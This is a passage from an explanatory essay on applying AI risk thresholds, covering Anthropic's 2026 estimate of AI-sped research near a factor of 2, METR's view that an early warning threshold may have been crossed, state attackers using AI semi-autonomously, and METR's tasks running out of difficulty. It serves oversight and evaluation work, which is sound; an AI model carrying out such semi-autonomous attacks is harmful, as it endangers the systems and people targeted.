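Anthropic's experience in 2026 shows that a threshold can be hard to apply even without a jump. In August the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of 2. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 in the private version of its report and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's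 Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

An early warning threshold is meant to lie well below the point of danger, so crossing it unnoticed reduces the safety margin without necessarily causing harm. But when reasonable analyses of the same quantity give values from 1.1 to 2.9, developers have a lot of room to interpret whether it has crossed a threshold of 2. They could reduce that room by acting when the upper end of the range reaches the threshold, rather than waiting for the central estimate to reach it.

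In 2025, the International AI Safety Report, which reviews the evidence on AI risks for governments, discussed attacks on software largely as future scenarios. The 2026 edition describes real incidents, including state-level attackers who used AI to carry out attacks semi-autonomously, as *5 Takes on Mythos* recounts. The same article describes Mythos as a dangerous threshold effect, in which a modest further gain in ability makes a much larger range of attacks practical. A margin based only on test scores can fail to account for this effect, so developers also need to estimate what each further gain would let an attacker do.

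Tests can also run out of difficult tasks. When METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its results in May 2026, it warned that its tasks at the time could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. A model far beyond that limit could score about the same as one just past it, so a jump there would hardly have shown in the scores. METR has since added much longer tasks. But if the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow about tenfold in a year, and METR would have to replace a task that now takes people a week with one that takes them more than two months.
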